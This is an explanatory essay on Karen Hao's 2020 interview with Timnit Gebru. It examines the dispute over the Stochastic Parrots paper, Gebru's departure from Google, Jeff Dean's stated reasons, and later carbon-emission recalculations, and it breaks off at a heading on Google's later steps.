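# Karen Hao's 2020 interview with Timnit Gebru about her departure from Google

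## What is the article, and what was the dispute about?

On 16 December 2020, MIT Technology Review published an interview by the journalist Karen Hao with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had left her post as co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team two weeks earlier. Her departure followed a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Google had told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take her name off it. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.

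Hao spoke to Gebru over Zoom on Monday 14 December. The magazine published the conversation as an "edited and condensed" Q&A, and Hao's podcast episode *Timnit Gebru Tells Her Story* includes highlights. Hao asked about Gebru's hiring, the building of her team and the fight over the paper, then about what governments, universities and conferences should do about research inside companies. Google declined to comment on the contents. Fortune (2020) reported that the company had been answering press questions about the departure by pointing to a staff email from its head of research. The interview therefore gives Gebru's account without a reply from Google, and Hao leans towards Gebru in the introduction, writing that Google "forced out" its ethics co-lead. The magazine later corrected one researcher's name and clarified a job title.

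Hao had already covered the dispute on 4 December, in MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*. That article summarises the disputed paper from a draft that Emily M. Bender, a University of Washington linguist and one of its authors, gave the magazine. Bender asked Hao not to publish the draft because the authors did not want so early a version in circulation. Neither Gebru nor Google would comment then beyond their social media posts, so the first article is mainly a source for the paper's contents, and the interview for Gebru's recollection of events. VentureBeat's *AI ethics pioneer's exit from Google involved research into risks and inequality* had also described a draft the day before Hao's article.

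### The people and the team

Gebru trained as an electrical engineer, designed audio circuitry at Apple and took a doctorate at Stanford in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), a long Wired article, describes her move from there into research on AI's harms. In February 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini, an MIT student, published Gender Shades, which tested commercial services that detect a person's gender from a photograph. The services were nearly perfect on white men but highly inaccurate on Black women. One of them belonged to Microsoft, Gebru's employer at the time. Her next project, Datasheets for Datasets, proposed that AI engineers document their training data in much the way that standard data sheets document hardware components. Engineers at Apple had studied such a sheet for every component they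 considered. Gebru had also cofounded Black in AI, a nonprofit for Black researchers in the field. Two senior Google researchers, Jeff Dean and Samy Bengio, met her at its 2017 workshop and suggested she join them.

Gebru joined in September 2018 to co-lead the Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, who had moved from Microsoft to Google in 2016 and formed the team in late 2017. Both reported to Bengio, a director at Google AI. His superiors were Megan Kacholia, vice president of engineering at Google Research, who ordered the paper withdrawn, and Dean, the senior vice president in charge of Google Research. Dean told staff in an email that he and Kacholia had made the decision. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed his email in full.

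The team had about twelve members, including social scientists whom Gebru and Mitchell had lobbied to hire. Its main job was research, but Mitchell also wanted it to change products, and sometimes it did. Gmail's Smart Reply feature, which suggests short answers to emails, defaulted to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer. A team member raised this with an engineer on the product, and after further talks Google removed gendered pronouns from the suggestions. In January 2019 Mitchell, Gebru and seven collaborators introduced Model Cards, short documents that record where an algorithm works well and where it works poorly. Google's cloud division adopted them, for instance to show the public how its face detection performed on different kinds of images. The team achieved these changes by persuasion; according to Simonite, product groups did not regularly set aside engineers for such work,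 and Mitchell sometimes wrote the code herself.

### What language models were in 2020

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the published form of the disputed paper, defines a language model by the task it trains on. The system receives text with a piece missing, either the next word or one in the middle, and learns to estimate what is likely to fill the gap. By 2020 engineers could adapt a model trained this way to answer questions or summarise documents, using a small amount of further data. Results kept improving as the models grew, so laboratories kept enlarging them. Five of the twelve models in the paper's table show how quickly they grew; parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

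| Model | Year | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Google) | 2019 | 340 million | 16 GB |
| MegatronLM (NVIDIA) | 2019 | 8.3 billion | 174 GB |
| T-NLG (Microsoft) | 2020 | 17 billion | 174 GB |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 175 billion | 570 GB |
| Switch-C (Google) | 2021 | 1.57 trillion | 745 GB |

Google had a direct commercial interest in the technology. In October 2019, Dean and two search executives presented BERT to reporters as a way for the search engine to understand long queries. When a reporter asked whether the advertising team used it too, one executive was sure that it must. Such models came to be used in almost every English query, according to Fast Company's *Timnit Gebru's ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics*. Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits* put Search revenue at $26.3 billion for a single quarter of 2020. The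 models' wide use and the size of Search revenue explain why critics suspected a business motive for suppressing the paper, but they do not prove there was one.

### The Stochastic Parrots paper

The paper began in September 2020, after Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of language models and that nobody from their team had been invited. Gebru messaged Bender on Twitter to ask whether she had written anything on the ethics of the technology. Bender had not, and the two decided to write something together. In her slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) calls the result a survey and position paper with no new data analysis or experiments. Its case depends on its interpretation of other people's findings and on four lines of argument.

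"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" begins with the energy and money used to train large language models. It draws on earlier estimates, including one that a method of improving English-to-German translation gained 0.1 on BLEU, a standard translation score, for about $150,000 of computing. Its main objection is that climate change first harms places such as the Maldives and flood-stricken Sudan, while companies build the largest models for English and nothing comparable for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. It adds that the expense keeps poorer researchers out of the field. The paper recommends that researchers report energy use and treat efficiency as a measure of a model's quality.

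The second argument is that even a very large sample of the web can be unrepresentative. Bender and colleagues describe how each stage of collecting training data skews the sample. Young people and people in rich countries are more likely to have internet access. The developers of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, gathered pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Filters then remove more text. The makers of one large dataset discarded every page containing any of about 400 listed words, most of them related to sex, which would also have removed some writing by gay and transgender people. A model trained on the remaining text can repeat the prejudices in it. The model's language also becomes dated, because retraining is too expensive to keep up with movements, such as Black Lives Matter, that change how people speak. Auditors cannot easily find these faults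 afterwards, because the automatic tools that score text for toxicity have biases of their own and auditors must know in advance which groups to check for. Bender and colleagues therefore recommend collecting only as much text as the budget allows someone to document.

Bender and colleagues also criticize the direction of research. About a quarter of the papers they sampled from three leading language-technology conferences since 2018 cited BERT, and much of this work measured how well such models did on tests of language understanding. They argue that this work took time from other approaches, including ones that need less data and could serve more languages. They also argue that high scores on the tests do not show understanding, for two reasons. First, studies from 2019 and 2020 had found models exploiting accidental cues in the test questions. Second, they hold that a language pairs forms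 with meanings, whereas training text supplies only the forms. The first reason concerns particular models and tests. Only the second, a theoretical argument, could support the paper's general claim that no understanding takes place in these systems.

The paper's title comes from its last argument. People who read fluent text automatically imagine a writer with something to convey. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model has no such intention and strings together sequences of words according to how often they combined in its training text, without reference to meaning, so readers supply the meaning themselves. The paper calls such a model a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by probability. The harms it lists include easily produced propaganda for extremist recruiters, insults and stereotypes for which no one is responsible, and mistranslations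 that readers take for a person's own words. In its example of mistranslation, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Much of this concern holds even if the paper's theory of meaning is wrong, because it depends on readers trusting the text and on no one being accountable for it.

Bender and colleagues call on researchers to weigh costs before they build, imagine in advance how a project might fail, and consult the people it could hurt. They do not ask for a ban, and they concede that large models may help with tasks such as automatic captioning. They also ask whether developers could watermark synthetic text so that others can detect it. Mitchell expected readers to find the paper boring, and an academic who saw the submitted version told Simonite that it was "middle of the road".

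### Who wrote it

Seven people wrote the paper. Bender lists them as herself and Angelina McMillan-Major, both then at the University of Washington, and Gebru, Mitchell, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, all then at Google. This agrees with Dean's email, in which he wrote that Gebru worked with "four fellow Googlers" and some outside collaborators. In MIT Technology Review on 4 December, Hao instead wrote of "six coauthors", four of them Google researchers. Her numbers match Bender's if she was not counting Gebru, although she also wrote of "the six collaborators" as if that were everyone. Bender had asked Hao not to name the others, for fear of repercussions.

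The version published in March 2021 at FAccT, the academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, lists four authors. Bender and McMillan-Major kept their university affiliation, and Gebru gave hers as Black in AI. The fourth is "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". *The stochastic masquerade*, an essay on the affair, identifies this as Mitchell's pseudonym, and Charrington introduces Mitchell as a co-author in *Can Language Models Be Too Big?*, a podcast episode with her and Bender. Mitchell was still a Google employee on 22 January 2021, when the final text was due, and Google still did not allow its staff to appear as authors. The listed authors credit seven people with the work in their acknowledgments and explain that an employer made some of them remove their names. They thank Prabhakaran, Díaz, Hutchinson and Bengio only for comments. The draft that Hao read cited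 128 works, and the published paper cites 158.

### Timeline

Reports disagree about when Google approved the paper in its internal publication review, which checks employees' papers before they go to a conference or journal. VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) cites a letter in which Gebru's colleagues say the approval came in September. Vice reported that Gebru submitted the paper for review on 7 October and received approval the next day. October is more likely, since Gebru and her co-authors were working towards a FAccT deadline that Bender gives as 7 October, though by Vice's dates the approval came a day after that deadline. The later entries follow Simonite and the interview.

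- **7–8 October 2020:** The paper passes internal publication review, and the authors submit it to FAccT.
- **19 November:** Kacholia tells Gebru in a video meeting to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names, and sets 27 November as the deadline.
- **26 November:** Bengio reads Gebru a document listing objections to the paper. She writes a six-page response.
- **27 November:** Gebru sends the response to Kacholia.
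- **30 November:** Kacholia asks Gebru to confirm that she has withdrawn the paper or removed the names.
- **1 December:** Gebru emails Kacholia a set of conditions. She also sends a critical email to Brain Women and Allies, an internal Google mailing list.
- **2 December:** Kacholia rejects the conditions by email and tells Gebru that her employment will end sooner than she had proposed. Gebru announces her exit on Twitter.

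## What does Gebru say happened, and how far do other records support it?

Gebru spoke to Hao twelve days after her departure, when the events were fresh in her mind and the dispute was ongoing. She said that one of her aims was to make sure "the narrative around what's going on with me is accurate", so she had a stake in how people told the story. The interview is good evidence of what she saw, wrote and received, weaker evidence of what she heard from colleagues, and weaker still of what executives intended, which she could only infer. Hao also cut the conversation for publication, so an event may be missing because Gebru left it out, Hao did not ask about it, or Hao removed it.

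Three other records help to check Gebru's account. She wrote her email to Brain Women and Allies on 1 December, before she knew she would lose her job the next day, so her departure cannot have influenced it. Later that month she spoke to NPR's Steve Inskeep in *Google Researcher Discusses Departure*, and he warned listeners that they would hear one side of a personnel decision. Both records are in her own words, so they can show only that she was consistent. Simonite's June 2021 Wired investigation is the best check because he also had sources inside Google and put questions to the company, though he too relies on Gebru for many scenes.

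### Working at Google

Gebru told Hao that she had joined Google with misgivings. She wanted to return to the San Francisco Bay Area and help with an office Google was opening in Accra, but several people had warned her about Google Research. According to Simonite, some of the warnings came from women who had worked at Google Brain, the AI lab that housed the Ethical AI team. BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* also describes Gebru's early reservations, and quotes Mitchell as saying that she herself had joined Google expecting discrimination.

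Gebru says that people at Google, whom she does not name, resisted making her a manager. They wanted to know whether she understood that she could be fired and that a manager represents the company, and some thought she seemed too unhappy for the role. She heard this from Bengio, who had to pass the questions on. She then asked others who had become managers at her level, and none had faced such a discussion. She does not say how many people she asked. Simonite does not report this episode, but he does report a similar complaint she made to Dean, that a man with less experience had joined Google Brain at a more senior level. Google then promoted her, and Dean explained that the hiring committee had not seen her full résumé. She doubted the explanation.

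Gebru says she was the first Black woman to work as a research scientist at Google and that two more followed, among "hundreds and hundreds" of colleagues. She could have known this from experience. Her statement that Black women made up 1.6% of Google's workforce, and less of its research division, would need company data to support it, and she cites none. She also told Hao that women made up 14% of the research organisation's hires and 39% of Bengio's. In the email, which Platformer published in full, she gave the same numbers more cautiously, as "14% or so" and "from what I understand". The 14% figure came up in connection with a document that two colleagues were writing, and it covered only that year's hires, not all staff. Both figures are therefore second-hand.

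In the email, Gebru used the percentages to argue that leaders had no incentive to hire women and faced no consequences for failing to. Google later gave that argument some support when Dean announced that progress on diversity would count in top executives' performance reviews. Simonite suggests this may have been a quiet concession to Gebru.

Gebru says she helped hire the team's social scientists. The team received 300 applications and read them by hand so that recruiters could not filter out certain groups. It held short calls with twenty-odd candidates, interviewed ten on site and hired two. No other record gives these numbers.

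Hao's interview doesn't include a colleague's view of Gebru, but Simonite quotes an unnamed Google researcher who called her behaviour "very far outside the norm". The researcher gave an example from an internal mailing list in the summer of 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests. A man had posted enthusiastically about a new text-generating system. Gebru replied with another woman's warning that such systems sometimes produce racist and sexist language, and when later replies ignored her comment, she called this a common and toxic pattern. An argument followed. The researcher thought such disputes made some people avoid her or certain technical subjects. Gebru accepts that the exchange became heated but says it forced attention to how Google treated women. This is only one anonymous colleague's account, but the episode does show that some people found her confrontational. The researcher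 could easily be describing the same conduct as Gebru, who had told Hao that leaders treat people like her as troublemakers when they speak up.

Gebru also wrote in the email that she and a colleague had hired lawyers who threatened to sue Google, and that Google then backed off. In Simonite's fuller account, the two women had warned Dean that a male researcher had previously been accused of sexual harassment. After Google fired the man, his lawyers accused the women of defamation, and Google's lawyers advised them to find their own counsel. The women's lawyers told Google that it had a duty to represent its employees, and the women heard no more about it. Google told Bloomberg that it had begun investigating as soon as it received reports about the man. Simonite's account broadly matches Gebru's email, but in it the lawyers remind Google of a legal duty, which is milder than threatening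 to sue.

### The order to withdraw the paper

Every account places the meeting with Kacholia on Thursday 19 November, a week before Thanksgiving. Gebru wrote in her email that the invitation appeared at about 2 p.m. for a meeting at 4:30, and that nobody would tell her the subject beforehand. She told Hao, "I started crying", which gave the article its title. She explained that she had stopped arguing about diversity to concentrate on her research, and now Google was coming for the research as well. She gave Inskeep a similar reason, saying that researchers are used to rejection but that she was upset at receiving an order after having to fight for everything at Google.

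Gebru says in the interview that the meeting took place the day before she was due to go on vacation, but in the email she says it was a week before. Simonite reports that she set out on a road trip on Saturday 28 November, nine days after the meeting, which fits the email better. She may have started her leave before she travelled, or misspoken, or editing of the interview may have blurred the order of events. This difference does not affect the date of the meeting.

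A more important difference is in how the accounts describe Google's order. In the email and on NPR, Gebru says that Google told her to retract the paper. In Hao's interview, she mentions the alternative of removing the Google researchers' names only when she quotes Kacholia's follow-up message. Simonite describes both options from the start. Under the second, Bender and her student could have published the paper without the Google researchers. Gebru's shorter version makes the order sound more absolute than it was, although either option meant that she and her Google colleagues would give up public credit for their work.

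Gebru told Hao that she kept asking what Google wanted, such as whether to add a section or remove one. She said her reply addressed "whatever feedback I can gather", a phrase explained in the email and the Wired article but not in the published interview. Kacholia had told Bengio to read Gebru the document of objections but not to send it to her. According to Simonite, who drew on Gebru's recollection and notes made at the time, the document proposed no specific edits. Its objections were that the paper treated its topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture. It also included the claim that Google had "engineered" all its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described.

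Gebru is the main source for what the document contained, but Google's side supports her account of the secrecy around it. Dean wrote that she had demanded the exact feedback and the identity of everyone consulted, which she would have had no reason to do if she already had them. Google also told Simonite that managers were not more open partly because they feared she would spread the feedback around the company. This claim has the firmest outside support of any she made about how Google handled the paper.

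Gebru titled her six-page response "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google". She wrote in her covering email on Friday that she hoped for "further conversation rather than just further orders". Gebru says Kacholia replied on Monday, asking only for confirmation that Gebru had complied, and Simonite reports the same. Gebru had lost her work account by the time she quoted these messages to Hao, so the exact wording may come from memory. In her email to Brain Women and Allies, she described her response as "completely ignored". She inferred this from a curt reply, since Kacholia could have read all six pages and kept to the decision.

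Gebru defended the paper's scholarship by pointing to its 128 references. She also described asking for comments from people who had built large language models, people who studied bias in them, people who used them, and people likely to disagree with the authors. The email puts the total at more than 30 researchers. Both claims are first-hand, and no outside reader's account confirms them. Gebru told Hao that the authors still had a whole document of feedback to work through before the paper came out.

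In her email, Gebru also says that she told public relations and policy staff about the project before writing began, and that in two months they did nothing but ask for updates. Simonite's reporting supports the claim that people knew early. Gebru informed the communications department, and in October Dean replied to her description of the draft that he "would definitely learn from reading it". Marian Croak, an engineering executive on one of Google's internal review panels, asked for a copy. These exchanges show that senior staff knew the paper's subject, but none of them had approved the text.

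Hao asked whether Google had restricted the team's research before. Gebru said she felt that Google had "watered down" results after public relations and policy staff objected to wording or particular details, but she named no paper. Simonite found earlier cases of caution. Internal debate delayed Google's first paper on fairness in machine learning for months, and Mitchell had several rounds of meetings with lawyers over a study of software that detects smiles. Both cases predate Gebru's arrival, and Simonite doesn't report that findings were altered in either. After Gebru left, the Google researcher Nicholas Carlini complained internally that company lawyers had played down the problems reported in another language-model paper. His complaint is closer to what Gebru described and makes her description plausible, but it doesn't confirm that the same thing had happened to her team.

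### The exit

The published interview goes from Kacholia's Monday message to Gebru losing her job, leaving out the two emails Gebru sent in between, on 1 December. According to Simonite's summary of the email to Kacholia, Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise, she would leave once she had had time to make sure her team was stable. Google treats this email as a resignation.

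The other email went to Brain Women and Allies. Gebru told readers to stop writing documents about diversity, because no one held leaders to account, and described the order to retract the paper as "silencing marginalized voices". She recommended pressure from outside the company instead, such as from the Congressional Black Caucus, a group of Black members of the US Congress. She believed the caucus had first made technology companies report their diversity figures. Kacholia objected to parts of this email as behaviour unfit for a Google manager when she ended Gebru's employment the next day.

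The interview does not mention that Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving, or that Google had complained about her message to colleagues. This is the largest gap in the account. It may not be Gebru's doing, and Hao was not hiding Gebru's conditions for staying, since she had reported Dean's description of them in MIT Technology Review on 4 December. On NPR, Inskeep did mention that Gebru had written that she might have to leave.

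Other records strongly support Gebru's account of how she learned the news. She told Hao that she heard it from her direct reports. Mind Matters' *Google’s Leading AI Ethics Researcher Fired, Amid Controversy* (2020) reproduces her tweet from the evening of 2 December, which said that her manager's manager had apparently emailed her staff to accept a resignation she had not given. Simonite adds that she was in a rented flat in Austin, Texas, when one of her staff messaged her, "You resigned??" She then found Kacholia's email in her personal inbox. She also told Hao that Google had cut off her corporate account completely, and both MIT Technology Review and Platformer reported within days that she had no access to it. Gebru thought that her team had stayed up together until four or five in the morning, and Simonite reports a tearful video call that lasted until early the next day.

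The claim that Google went "around Samy" is partly observation and partly inference. Gebru could see that Kacholia, not Bengio, gave the order, followed up on it and ended her employment. Only Bengio and the executives would know whether anyone consulted him first. Gebru says he was "horrified". He later left Google for Apple, but Simonite gives no statement from him about the decision.

### Gebru's explanation of the cause

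Hao asked whether the events were about the paper or whether other factors were involved. "I don't know," Gebru answered, adding that she did not think the outcome was "just about this paper". She presented her explanations as inferences. Perhaps managers had expected her to stay quiet, she said, and were surprised when she pushed back. She suspected certain vice presidents were behind what happened but did not name them. She assumed that someone else had written Dean's email to staff, and she could not imagine that he had started the process, though it surprised her that he had approved it.

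She was a little more definite elsewhere. She told Inskeep that her "best guess" was that Google had been looking for a reason to dismiss her, largely because she spoke up and because of the kinds of papers she wanted to write. Kahn (2020) had reported in Fortune on 4 December that she said Google fired her after she questioned its commitment to diversity in an email to colleagues. These explanations are compatible, since the argument over the paper led to the email, but they differ in emphasis.

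Six months later, Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper or why, or why Gebru's resistance led to her leaving so quickly. One Google employee told him that research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising. Other people suspected that groups with closer ties to the product teams felt Gebru's team was encroaching on their work. Gebru's "I don't know" fits the evidence better than any single proposed cause.

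### Later accounts by Hao and Gebru

Hao's book *Empire of AI*, published in May 2025, draws on some 300 interviews with around 260 people, as well as correspondence and documents, according to the podcast host Justin Hendrix, who interviewed her about it. That is a far broader base than one conversation with Gebru, but the reporting centres on OpenAI. Hendrix counts 90 interviewees from OpenAI and 40 from a group of five other companies that includes Google DeepMind. The amount of research behind the book therefore doesn't show how much it can add about a few days inside Google Research in 2020.

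Gebru now states a cause. Her 2026 profile on the social network Mastodon says that Google fired her for writing about the dangers of large language models and for raising awareness of workplace discrimination. The profile links to the Wired investigation, whose author found the reason unclear. The summary of *Deep Unlearning*, a Democracy Now! broadcast interview with her from August 2026, mentions only the paper. Neither source offers new evidence about what Google's executives were thinking, so Gebru's greater certainty does not come from anything the executives disclosed.

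As of December 2026, Gebru's memoir, *Deep Unlearning*, is due from Atria/One Signal in the United States on 16 February 2027 and from Verso in Britain on 2 March. The American publicity attributes her firing to "raising the alarm about bias", while the British publicity attributes it to the Stochastic Parrots paper. Both are sales copy and may not reflect what she writes. The memoir would be most useful as evidence if it included her 1 December email to Kacholia, which Simonite summarises but does not reproduce.

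## What did Google answer, and do its reasons hold up?

Google declined to comment on the interview, so its case depends mainly on the email that Dean sent to staff on 3 December 2020, the morning after Gebru announced her exit. Dean then posted the email online with more material on how Google reviews research. In MIT Technology Review, Hao quoted him as writing that Google aims to "rival peer-reviewed journals" in how carefully it checks papers. The email Platformer printed lacks that line, so it probably comes from the longer version. Dean claimed that Gebru had resigned, that her paper had skipped a two-week review, and that it had ignored relevant research.

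### Resignation or firing

According to Dean, Gebru wrote that she would leave Google and "work on an end date" unless it met several conditions. He said two of them were that Google identify everyone he and Kacholia had consulted about the paper and share the exact feedback. Gebru's early statements mostly agree with this. Fortune (2020) reported on 3 December that she had told Bloomberg she would resign after a transition period if Google would not address her concerns, and NPR (2020) reported that she had threatened to resign. But by 7 December, according to VentureBeat, Gebru and Mitchell were denying that she had ever offered to resign. The denial is consistent with what she told Bloomberg only if a conditional offer to resign does not count as an offer.

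Dean did not tell staff that Google had brought Gebru's leaving date forward. Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru* quotes more of Kacholia's email to Gebru than Simonite does, including the reason for the earlier date. Kacholia wrote that Gebru's employment should end faster "because certain aspects of the email you sent last night" were inconsistent with what Google expects of a manager, referring to Gebru's message to Brain Women and Allies. Gebru therefore lost her remaining time at Google because of her conduct, not the conditions she had set. Dean mentioned the message only near the end of his email, where he regretted that hundreds of people had received a call to stop work on "critical DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Gebru had asked them to stop writing documents and to press for accountability from leaders instead.

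John Langford (2020), in *What is the Right Response to Employer Misbehavior in Research?*, argued that Google had fired Gebru and called it a resignation. Langford, a machine-learning researcher who knew Gebru from Microsoft's New York lab, pointed out that only an employee can resign. Gebru had threatened to leave, and Google had then "declared her resigned". A commenter on his blog objected that Gebru had said she would resign if Google refused her demands, so Google had accepted her offer when it refused them. Langford replied that he had not seen the exact text and did not expect an unbiased legal opinion unless Gebru sued. But he wrote that many employees threaten to leave and employers usually try to keep them. To him, Google's response suggested that it had been looking for an excuse.

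The commenter is right that a person can resign conditionally, and Langford's definition does not rule that out. But Google did not accept what Gebru had offered. She wanted to agree on a last day after her vacation and leave once her team was stable, whereas Google removed her at once and gave a separate reason. Langford's suspicion that this reason was an excuse is harder to support, because Kacholia may have decided only after reading the mailing-list email.

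Vice gave two further arguments that Google fired Gebru. The first was that her manager, Bengio, knew of no resignation, but this is weak evidence because Gebru had sent her conditions to Kacholia. The second was that California law treats workers as fired if they announce a leaving date and their employer then dismisses them immediately.

Guidance from California's Employment Development Department, which handles unemployment benefits, supports a narrower version of this rule. *Voluntary Quit VQ 135* treats a resignation as a discharge if the employer ends the job before the worker's chosen date and she loses wages as a result. In one case, a worker gave notice on 24 October that she would leave on 15 November, but her employer let her work only until the end of October. The state's appeals board ruled that the employer had discharged her. In another, an employer ended a worker's job on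 26 December, a few days before her chosen date, but paid her up to the date she had chosen. The board ruled that she had quit. Vice left out the condition about pay, and Dean did not mention whether Google paid Gebru beyond 2 December.

Gebru also differed from them because she had not fixed a date and might not have left at all. A closer case, which helps Google more, involved a worker who resigned effective whenever her employer found a replacement. The board held that she had quit, although the employer controlled the timing. But that worker had already decided to leave, while Gebru had offered to stay if Google met her terms. The department also recognises separations that are neither a quit nor a discharge, in which each side reasonably believes that the other ended the job. Google could argue that it honestly read Gebru's email as a resignation, though this would not explain why it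 moved the date.

All these rules concern unemployment benefits. California EDD's *Preface PR 5* describes the guide as a reference on unemployment insurance law for staff who interview claimants. The California Chamber of Commerce gives employers similar advice in CalChamber Alert's *Terminating Employee Who Has Given Two Weeks’ Notice* (2015), also in answer to a question about benefits. SHRM's *HR Topic* adds that employers need not pay for the notice period when no contract or policy requires notice, but that the department will then probably find that they terminated the worker. The guidance could help decide whether Gebru was eligible for benefits, but it does not settle whether Google broke any other law, and Vice stated it too broadly. In ordinary language, "fired" is still the better word for what happened on 2 December. Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving, but Google ended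 her job that day, against her wishes and partly in response to her conduct.

### The two-week rule

Dean wrote that Google requires two weeks for review, but the authors had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline. He added that someone had approved it and the authors had submitted it without waiting for reviewers' feedback. Vice's dates for the review, which took a day, support his account of the timing. Gebru's colleagues disputed whether Google normally enforced the two-week rule.

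They replied in a letter published on 7 December by Google Walkout for Real Change, the employee group behind a 2018 protest. According to VentureBeat, they wrote that a subject expert and Bengio had approved the paper, and that nearly 30 colleagues had assessed it before it entered the formal process. Dean concedes in his account that the paper was approved. If the approval came too soon, the people who gave it were at least partly responsible.

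The letter also cited data from Google's internal reviews. Vice reported that most approvals came right before the deadline and 41% came after it. The data shows when reviewers approved papers, not when authors handed them in for review, so some of the late approvals may have followed a full two-week review. Still, authors had presumably submitted their papers by the deadline, so the 41% approved afterward are hard to reconcile with a strict rule. The figures come from colleagues who were campaigning for Gebru, and Google did not immediately respond to Vice's request for comment.

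The paper's late submission for review in October also does little to explain the order to withdraw it in November. Kacholia gave the order six weeks after the paper was approved, which was three times as long as Dean said reviewers needed. Gebru's colleagues complained that leaders had provided no written feedback and no chance to revise, with more than a month left before the final text was due.

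Nicolas Le Roux, a Google AI researcher in Montreal, questioned Dean's account of the review's purpose. He wrote on Twitter that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". He could speak only for his own work, and Google had looked closely at the content of some papers before, as Mitchell's meetings with lawyers over her smile-detection study show. Other Google researchers told Simonite that AI papers often met internal objections but that authors could usually resolve them with managers. Langford, who said Microsoft Research had no comparable internal review, judged from other researchers' reactions that withdrawing an approval was highly unusual. Google's refusal to let the authors answer its objection to the paper's content was therefore extraordinary, though the objection itself was not.

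### The missing research

Dean objected to the paper's content because it discussed the environmental impact of large models but "disregarded subsequent research showing much greater efficiencies", and raised concerns about bias without considering recent work on reducing it. He named no studies. Hao, who had read the draft, reported that it mentioned several efforts to shrink models and cut their computing costs but argued that these were not enough, so "disregarded" was too strong. Dean may have had a better case on bias, because the work that Hao saw mentioned was about measuring bias, not reducing it.

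Newer research could make a large difference to carbon estimates, including the best-known one in this field. The draft referred to a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues. They estimated that training a language model with neural architecture search, an automated method that tries many designs to find a good one, would emit the equivalent of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is about as much as five average American cars emit over their lifetimes. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) recalculated the figure for the same search as 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. Dean is a co-author of that paper.

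The two figures differ because Strubell's team had to estimate from outside. It assumed a widely available type of processor and a data centre of average American efficiency. Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, knew how the search had actually worked and which hardware and data centre had run it. They calculate the energy used in training as follows:

energy in kWh = hours × number of processors × average watts per processor × overhead ÷ 1,000

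The overhead is the data centre's total energy use divided by what the computing equipment uses, so 1.5 means that cooling and other systems add 50%. Multiplying the energy by the emissions per kilowatt-hour of the electricity supply gives the carbon footprint. Patterson and colleagues apply this to a single training run of one model, Transformer (Big), on eight processors in two different settings:

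| | Standard processors, average US data centre | Google processors, Google's Iowa data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3.5 days | 0.81 days |
| Average power per processor | 296 W | 229 W |
| Overhead | 1.59 | 1.11 |
| Energy used | 316 kWh | 40 kWh |
| Emissions per kWh | 0.429 kg | 0.080 kg |
| Total emissions | 136 kg | 3 kg |

The same run emits over 40 times less in Google's data centre. Much of the difference comes from how Google counts clean energy. The company subtracts the clean power it buys on the local grid in the same hour. Without that subtraction, the gap shrinks to about sevenfold. This single training run illustrates the method but does not break down the 88-fold correction, which also depended on how the search itself worked.

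The recalculation partly supports Dean's objection. A reader who took 284 tonnes as the emissions from training a typical model would be badly misled, and a search only has to be done once. Patterson and colleagues report that the design this search found saved 48 tonnes when Google trained a chatbot called Meena, 15 times what the search had emitted. But training Meena still produced 96 tonnes, which by the paper's conversion equals 80 passengers' return flights between San Francisco and New York. The environmental impact of large models is therefore not trivial even by the newer figures.

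Gebru and her co-authors could not have cited the recalculation, which appeared in April 2021, four months after Dean's email and a month after their own paper. They also could not easily have done it themselves. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers rarely publish the necessary details and that outsiders struggle to recover them later. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) reports that estimates for papers that omitted their emissions have been wrong by factors of 100 to 100,000. If Google's staff already knew in November 2020 that the 284-tonne figure was far too high, they could have told Gebru and asked her to change it.

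An error that large should be corrected, but it does not invalidate the paper's argument about who suffers the climate damage and who can afford to do the research. Patterson and colleagues endorse similar remedies. They want researchers to publish their energy use, and they want efficiency to count in judging a model, partly because cheaper training lets more people take part.

Simonite points out that only one of the paper's eight sections was about energy. Dean brought it up so often that some colleagues joked that his objection to "Parrots section three" would end up on his tombstone. Authors usually just add missing citations, and Bender told Hao that she was open to suggestions. Gebru likewise said in her MIT Technology Review interview that what happened was not peer review, because people she could not identify had the power to shut the research down.

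The alternative of removing the Google authors' names also fits Dean's explanation poorly, because any gaps in the paper's research would remain. Google may have wanted to keep its name off work it considered substandard, or off criticism of a technology it sold. Either motive would explain the offer, and the documents do not show which was stronger.

FAccT's reviewers then accepted the paper, which counts against Dean's statement that it "didn't meet our bar for publication", especially if Google's bar was meant to resemble a journal's. The draft may still have missed relevant research, since reviewers can accept a paper and ask for additions, and the published version cites 30 more works than the draft Hao saw. A company could also publish this kind of criticism of its own technology. Kahn (2020), in *Google’s ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this*, notes that OpenAI's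 paper introducing GPT-3 had a substantial section on bias and environmental harm. The GPT-3 paper won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that same month.

### Google's later steps

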